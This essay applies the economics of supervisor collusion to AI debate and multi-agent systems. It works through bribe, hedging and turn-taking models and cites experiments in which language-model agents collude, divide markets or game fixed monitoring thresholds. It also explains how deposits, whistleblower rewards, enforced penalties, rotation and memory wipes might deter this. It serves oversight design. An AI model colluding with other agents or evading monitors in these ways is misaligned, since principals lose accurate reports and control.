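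Tirole's model has a principal, a supervisor and a worker. In his main example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the supervisor inspects a sample. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived. If nobody can make secret payments, the principal can give the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on the supervisor's report. If secret payments are possible, the supervisor and the worker do best by choosing the report that brings them the most money in total and sharing the money. The principal would then do better not to hire a supervisor. Tirole notes that this extreme result can change if the principal also observes something related to the parts' quality.

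The principal can also pay the supervisor for reporting bad news. *Moral Hazard*, a set of MIT lecture notes, contains a small model of how large this reward must be. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose a job is worth 30 points to the principal. Half the time it is easy and costs the worker nothing, and half the time it is hard and costs 10 points. Only the worker knows which, so the principal pays 10 points for every job and keeps 20. Now the principal hires a supervisor who finds proof that the job was easy in 80% of the easy cases, which is 40% of all jobs. With proof, the principal can pay the worker nothing, so an honest supervisor saves an average of 4 points per job and raises the principal's profit to 24, before the supervisor's wage.

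A worker with an easy job loses 10 points if the proof reaches the principal, and so would pay up to 10 to suppress it. Part of a bribe may be wasted, for example because the worker has to pay in favours instead of money. Let *g* be what the worker gains if the supervisor hides the proof, *k* the fraction of a bribe's value that reaches the supervisor, and *w* the supervisor's reward for presenting the proof. A bribe is feasible if

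*k*·*g* > *w*.

If half of every bribe is wasted, the principal has to offer the supervisor at least 5 points for proof. It pays this in 40% of jobs, so its profit is 22. If nothing is wasted, it has to offer 10, the full amount the proof saves, and its profit is 20, the same as without a supervisor.

Economists often simplify such problems with the collusion-proofness principle, which holds that the principal loses nothing by considering only contracts under which bribes are unprofitable. The reasoning is that a principal who can foresee a bribe can also foresee what everyone will end up with, and can write those final payments into the contract, making the bribe unnecessary.

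The principle can fail if the principal doesn't know how easily the others can pay each other. Suppose 90% of supervisors receive only a fifth of a bribe's value, while the other 10% receive all of it. A reward of 10 points would prevent every bribe but leave the principal with 20. A reward of 2 would prevent bribes to only 90% of supervisors but leave the principal with about 22.9, so it does better by tolerating some corruption. Anyone running contests between AI agents is likely to face the same uncertainty, because the agents may value things the organizer hasn't thought of.

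### A third agent that checks both debaters

In a debate, each debater supervises the other's answer. Once Alice has found a flaw in Bob's answer, a zero-sum reward already stops him from profitably buying her silence. The risk arises earlier, when the debaters decide how hard to look for flaws. A side bet at that stage saves both of them effort, and neither has anything to report afterwards.

The principal could add a third agent that reads the finished debate and takes the whole 10-point prize if it finds a serious flaw that both debaters missed. In the earlier model, a full hedge saves Alice and Bob 1.25 points of effort each. Suppose the third agent wins the prize in 50% of debates where they make no effort and in 10% of those where they argue in earnest. Hedging then reduces each debater's expected winnings by 40% of 5 points, or 2 points, which is more than the effort it saves. Hedging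 leaves them worse off whenever it raises the third agent's success rate by more than 25 percentage points.

Alice and Bob couldn't profitably bribe the third agent after it had found a flaw, because it would want at least 10 points to stay silent and they would lose exactly 10 if it reported the flaw. Tirole's principal wanted the supervisor to save it money, so it gained nothing from a reward this large. The principal of a debate wants the right answer, so it can give away the whole prize and still benefit.

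This proposal is based on the model and has not been tested. All three agents could still agree in advance to make no effort and split the prize. Adding a contestant also lets two agents make a deal against the third, as it did with the repaired scoring rules for forecasters. The third agent would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate trivial faults, so the judge would have to rule on its complaints.

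### When two agents become one

Side contracts sometimes help the principal. *Regulating trade among agents* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1990) analyses when a principal should let agents trade with each other, and the MIT notes give a version of the argument. Two agents who dislike risk each produce an output that depends on effort and luck. The principal can base each agent's pay on both outputs.

Relative pay is useful because it can filter out luck that the agents share. If a recession hurts two salespeople equally, the principal can judge each by how much they sold compared with the other. Neither then loses pay because of the recession, so the principal can offer stronger incentives without compensating them for as much risk.

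Now suppose the agents can see each other's effort and sign any contract they like. They will share their risks and choose the efforts that are best for them jointly, so the principal in effect employs one agent. If μ₁ and μ₂ measure how much each dislikes risk, the merged agent's dislike of risk, μ, satisfies

1/μ = 1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂.

The quantity 1/μ is called risk tolerance, and the formula adds the two agents' tolerances. A pair of identical agents is therefore half as risk-averse as either agent alone, so the principal can pay less to motivate the pair. But relative pay no longer works, because giving one agent a point for doing well and taking a point from the other leaves the pair's total unchanged.

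Which effect is larger depends on how correlated the agents' luck is. For two identical agents whose luck has correlation ρ, the risk that matters is proportional to 1 − ρ² without side contracts and to (1 + ρ)/2 with them. These are equal when ρ is one half. The table shows the principal's profit in one such case, scaled so that it would be 1 if the agents bore no risk.

| Correlation of luck | No side contracts | Full side contracts |
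|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Debate is worse than the case in the last row because its rewards are purely relative. Alice and Bob together receive 10 points whatever happens, so a merged pair, like an employee on a fixed salary, earns nothing extra by working harder. Full side contracting can't help the principal, however weakly Alice's and Bob's luck is correlated, unless the principal also changes how it pays them.

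### Competition or joint pay

*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) surveys five decades of research on the choice between relative and joint pay. It finds that relative pay tends to suit a principal when the agents' luck is positively correlated, when one agent's work can substitute for another's, or when the principal's assessments are subjective. In the last case, a fixed prize reassures agents that the principal won't mark everyone down to save money. Joint pay, which rewards all agents for what they achieve together, tends to suit a principal when the agents' work is complementary, or when they can pay each other, watch each other work, or meet repeatedly.

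Rewarding debaters relative to each other makes sense because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and because a judge's verdict is often subjective. But each debater can read everything the other writes, and the same two models may meet thousands of times. Relative rewards encourage collusion under these conditions.

Agents under relative pay can collude just by taking turns. Suppose the principal plants one flaw in each debater's answer, and finding the flaw in the other's answer takes effort worth 4 points. The principal awards 10 points if only one debater exposes a flaw, 5 points each if both do, and nothing if neither does. The last rule is meant to stop the debaters from both skipping the search.

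If both work, each nets 1 point. If they take turns, the one who works nets 6 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 3 per debate. The principal pays 10 points per debate either way, but when they take turns it learns of only half the flaws. A debater that cheated by working when it was supposed to rest would gain 1 point immediately. But if this ended the arrangement, the debater would come out ahead only if it valued the next debate less than a fifth as much as the current one.

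Joint pay makes taking turns unprofitable. Suppose each debater gets 5 points if both expose a flaw and nothing otherwise. Working together still nets each debater 1 point after effort, while taking turns now requires effort but earns nothing. Each also has a reason to make sure the other works, so the familiarity that helped them collude now helps the principal. Fleckinger and colleagues describe how a principal can use this mutual monitoring to provide incentives more cheaply.

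However, joint pay has its own weaknesses. If Alice expects Bob to do nothing, she should do nothing too, so both can end up idle. Fleckinger and colleagues identify multiple equilibria of this kind and free riding as the main problems with joint pay. If the agents can pay each other but can't see each other's effort, their side contracts don't help the principal and only restrict the schemes it can use.

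Joint pay has to depend on results that the principal can check. Otherwise, Alice and Bob could earn it by misleading the judge together. Planted flaws provide such results, but the principal may not be able to plant them in every debate. If it can do so in only one debate in ten, and the debaters can't tell which, each bonus has to be ten times as large to provide the same average incentive. Debaters that learned to recognise planted flaws could expose those and ignore the rest.

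The principal could also pay each debater separately for the planted flaws it exposes. Alice's pay would then not depend on how Bob did, so neither could gain by persuading the other to hold back. But the principal would lose the benefit of comparing two debaters on the same hard question, and neither debater would have a reason to help the other find a flaw.

### Rewarding the agent that reports a deal

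Competition authorities often break up cartels by promising leniency to the first member that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a European cartel of truck manufacturers. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The European Commission fined the other members a total of €2.93 billion in 2016.

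In 2017, Dong and colleagues adapted the idea to computing. They considered a customer who sends the same calculation to two cloud companies and compares the answers. The companies could save work by agreeing to return the same made-up answer. Under the first proposed contract, both companies pay deposits. If their answers differ, a third party repeats the calculation, and the honest company receives a reward from the cheat's deposit. The companies might respond with a side contract that fines whichever of them breaks their agreement. A further contract therefore rewards a company that secretly reports the side contract, so neither can trust the other to keep it.

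The cloud customer has an advantage over the principal of a debate because a trusted third party can repeat the calculation and find out who was right.

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scheme to groups of robots and other AI agents. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. A colluder can then report its partners anonymously, but it must do so before the plan causes damage and put down a second deposit of the same size. The manager watches whether the accused agents do what the report predicted. If they do, the first agent to report gets its own money back plus its partners' deposits. If they don't, the reporting agent loses its second deposit.

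With *n* colluders and a deposit of *D*, a successful reporter receives (*n* − 1)·*D*. The scheme works only if this exceeds what the agent would gain by continuing to collude. A full hedge gains Alice and Bob 1.25 points each per debate. If the manager could confirm every true report, a deposit of just over 1.25 would be enough for one debate, or just over 125 if the pair expected the deal to last 100 debates.

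#### True and false accusations

The reporting deposit is there to discourage false accusations, but it can also discourage true ones. Suppose the manager confirms a report about one other agent with probability *q*. The reporter gains *D* if the manager confirms it and loses *D* otherwise, an average of

*q*·*D* − (1 − *q*)·*D* = (2*q* − 1)·*D*.

If the manager can confirm 75% of true reports, Alice needs a deposit of at least 2.5 points to make reporting worth as much as the hedge in a single debate. The minimum rises to 12.5 points if the manager can confirm only 55%, and no deposit is large enough at 50% or below.

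The same formula applies to a false accusation, with *q* now the probability that the manager wrongly accepts it. An agent that falsely accuses one other agent loses on average if the manager accepts fewer than half of such accusations. If it accuses four others at once, it could win four deposits, so the manager must accept fewer than one in five for it to lose on average.

The scheme therefore needs a manager that can tell true reports from false ones fairly well. That may be possible if a debater can produce the terms of the bet or a record of the payment. It would be harder if the deal were only a shared understanding that both would hold back. The principal could test a specific prediction, for example by planting the kind of flaw that Alice says Bob will ignore.

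#### What the tests found

Liu and colleagues simulated a task that paid 100 points and let three language models choose whether to collude under different deposits. With no deposit and the least random setting, all three always colluded. At that setting, a deposit of 1,000 stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro from colluding, while stopping DeepSeek-V3.2 took 2,000. When the models' choices were more random, stopping some of them took 3,000 to 4,000.

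Both the reward and the anonymity seemed to reduce collusion. In one comparison with a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek colluded 63% of the time under the full scheme and 85% without anonymity. With a deposit of 500, ChatGPT-5.4 colluded 53% of the time with the reward and 67% without it.

These results suggest that language models respond to such incentives, but the results don't confirm the theory behind the scheme. Under its formula, the deposit should equal half the profit from all the tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the recommended deposit of 2,000 is large enough only if the profit on each task is at most 4 points out of a payment of 100. The models may therefore have been reacting to the description of a penalty without working out whether collusion would be profitable.

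Liu and colleagues also report that the scheme restored the group's performance to its normal level. However, they had specified that one colluder would make a valid report in those simulations. In the runs with false accusations, the manager rejected them all. The simulations therefore show the effect of successful reporting but don't measure how often reporting would succeed.

Anonymity would be much weaker in a debate. In the simulation, an outsider guessing which of ten agents had made a report would be right 10% of the time. But colluders know who was in on the plan, and if there were only two, Bob would know that Alice had reported him. He could then collect a penalty from her under a side contract that punished breaking their agreement, which anonymity was supposed to prevent.

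Reports of a deal are easier to obtain when someone who knows about it wants it revealed. In *Inducing Agents to Report Hidden Trades*, Leitner studies traders who can secretly promise the same asset to several parties and then default. He shows that a central body can get traders to report one another by limiting how much each may promise and naming those who reach the limit. Traders have an interest in knowing whether their partners have promised too much to others, but two debaters who have hedged with each other both want to keep the bet secret.

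#### What rewards for reporting cost

Idowu and colleagues warn that if a scheme rewards reports, agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Funding each reward entirely from the partners' deposits limits this, because two agents that report each other in turn only pass the same points back and forth. If the principal adds its own money, the agents can profit at its expense.

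The scheme may also discourage useful cooperation. Liu and colleagues tested it with two robot arms and a small robot car, all controlled by AI models. Without the scheme, one arm offered the car a share of its profit to block the other arm. With the scheme, the models avoided collusion and announced that they weren't colluding, to avoid being reported. This is useful when the arms are meant to compete, but if the principal also wanted them to share tools or warn each other of danger, it would have to define clearly what counted as collusion. Idowu and colleagues add that watching other agents for violations can distract an agent from its main task.

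### Enforced rules and written bans

A principal that can't rely on reports can look for signs of collusion and punish it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with telling agents not to collude. Two firms run by language models sold two products and chose how much of each to supply. Such firms can raise their profits by dividing the market, so that each supplies mostly one product.

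The researchers ran 90 games under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a program monitored the public market data and penalised signs that the firms were dividing the market. It started with a warning, then fined a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could then suspend it. A firm that changed its behaviour could earn credits that reduced its penalties.

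| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Games with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Firms' average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini's average score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). The enforced rules lowered the score in all six combinations of models tested. But in the earlier pricing experiments, a simple instruction to avoid collusion brought GPT-5-mini's prices down almost to cost. A written ban is easy to add and worth including, but its effect seems to depend on the game and the wording.

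The enforced rules worked partly through frequent punishment. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 games. Some of the fall in profits may therefore have come from the fines rather than from more competition.

The experiment may overstate how well the rules would work elsewhere, for two reasons. First, the program punished firms for patterns similar to those the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could improve their score by avoiding those patterns and colluding in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Second, firms under enforced rules received a notice every round about their status and how to recover, while those under the ban saw only a fixed text. Some of the improvement may have come from this feedback.

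The researchers give a simple condition for deterrence. If *p* is the probability that collusion leads to punishment, *S* the cost of the punishment and Δπ the profit from colluding, punishment is sufficient when

*p*·*S* ≥ Δπ.

For a full hedge between Alice and Bob, Δπ is 1.25 points each per debate. The penalty would have to be 5 points if a monitor caught a quarter of such deals, and 12.5 if it caught a tenth. Larger penalties make up for a weak monitor, but they also fall on honest debaters when the monitor flags them by mistake. With a 12.5-point penalty and a false-alarm rate of 5%, each honest debater would lose an average of 0.63 points per debate, a sixth of what it nets by competing.

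Enforcement can also punish agents for behaving sensibly. One of the program's warning signs is that both firms sharply change their output in the same direction at the same time, but honest firms might do this after a change in demand. In a debate, a rule against dropping objections would discourage debaters from conceding points the other side got right. Those concessions save the judge's time, and penalising them would encourage the nitpicking that critics in debate training already tend towards.

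### Keeping partners apart

The principal can also make side deals harder to enforce. Baliga and Sjöström observe in *Contracting with Third Parties* that the harder these deals are to enforce, the more easily the main contract can achieve the best outcome.

Tirole recommends blocking transfers of money, but he expects most secret payments to take other forms, because money leaves evidence. For example, workers can reward a foreman by not causing trouble, and defence contractors can give jobs to the officials they dealt with. Blocking all transfers also prevents useful payments, such as one agent buying data or computing time from another. If the principal allows transfers but records them, it should be careful about who sees the records, since disclosure to the other agents backfired in the bribery games.

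Another remedy is to keep relationships short. Tirole suggests that this is why some organisations move supervisors between jobs and why firms hire outside consultants, who have little time to build up favours with the people they assess. He also cites the anonymous reviewing of journal articles.

A principal can use the earlier calculations to estimate how much rotation it needs. If it pairs debaters at random from a pool of *N*, each can expect to meet any particular opponent once in every *N* − 1 debates. Suppose Alice has 100 debates left. In a pool of 26, she can expect to meet Bob four more times, which is the minimum for an unenforced 5-point bet to hold. In a pool of 101, she can expect to meet him once, which is just enough to sustain an unspoken truce. Larger pools should break up deals that depend on two particular debaters meeting again.

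Rotation would do much less to prevent side deals if the pool were all copies of one model, because they might all follow the same policy of going easy on each other. Using models from different developers might help. Idowu and colleagues cite a study in which having more agents and more varied algorithms each reduced collusion. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that firms run by two different models colluded about as much as firms run by the same one.

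Erasing the agents' memory between debates prevents them from recording favours, and a complete wipe ended the collusion in the code-checking experiment. But erasing memory also removes what the agents have learned. A red-team attacker that remembers how a defender responded to its last hundred prompts can choose the next one better than an attacker without that memory. Tirole acknowledges the same trade-off in human organisations, where long relationships give people better information about each other's work. A compromise would be to let agents keep general lessons but remove anything that identifies an opponent, although a debater might still recognise another by its style.

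Idowu and colleagues describe further measures that limit what agents know. Authorities often recommend sealed bids because a bidder can then break a cartel agreement without its partners noticing in time to respond. In a debate, the principal could have both sides submit their criticisms simultaneously, so that neither could wait to see whether the other was holding back. But debaters need to answer each other's arguments, so requiring simultaneous submissions after the first round would lose much of what makes debate useful.

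Several of these measures assume that an agent keeps a stable identity. A fine or a ban has little effect if a developer can replace the punished agent with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record. Idowu and colleagues call this an open problem because there is no agreed standard for when a modified model counts as a new one. A principal that trains its own debaters can avoid part of the problem by applying penalties during training, which changes the model itself. Those changes carry over to any copies, but so does anything the model has learned about avoiding detection.
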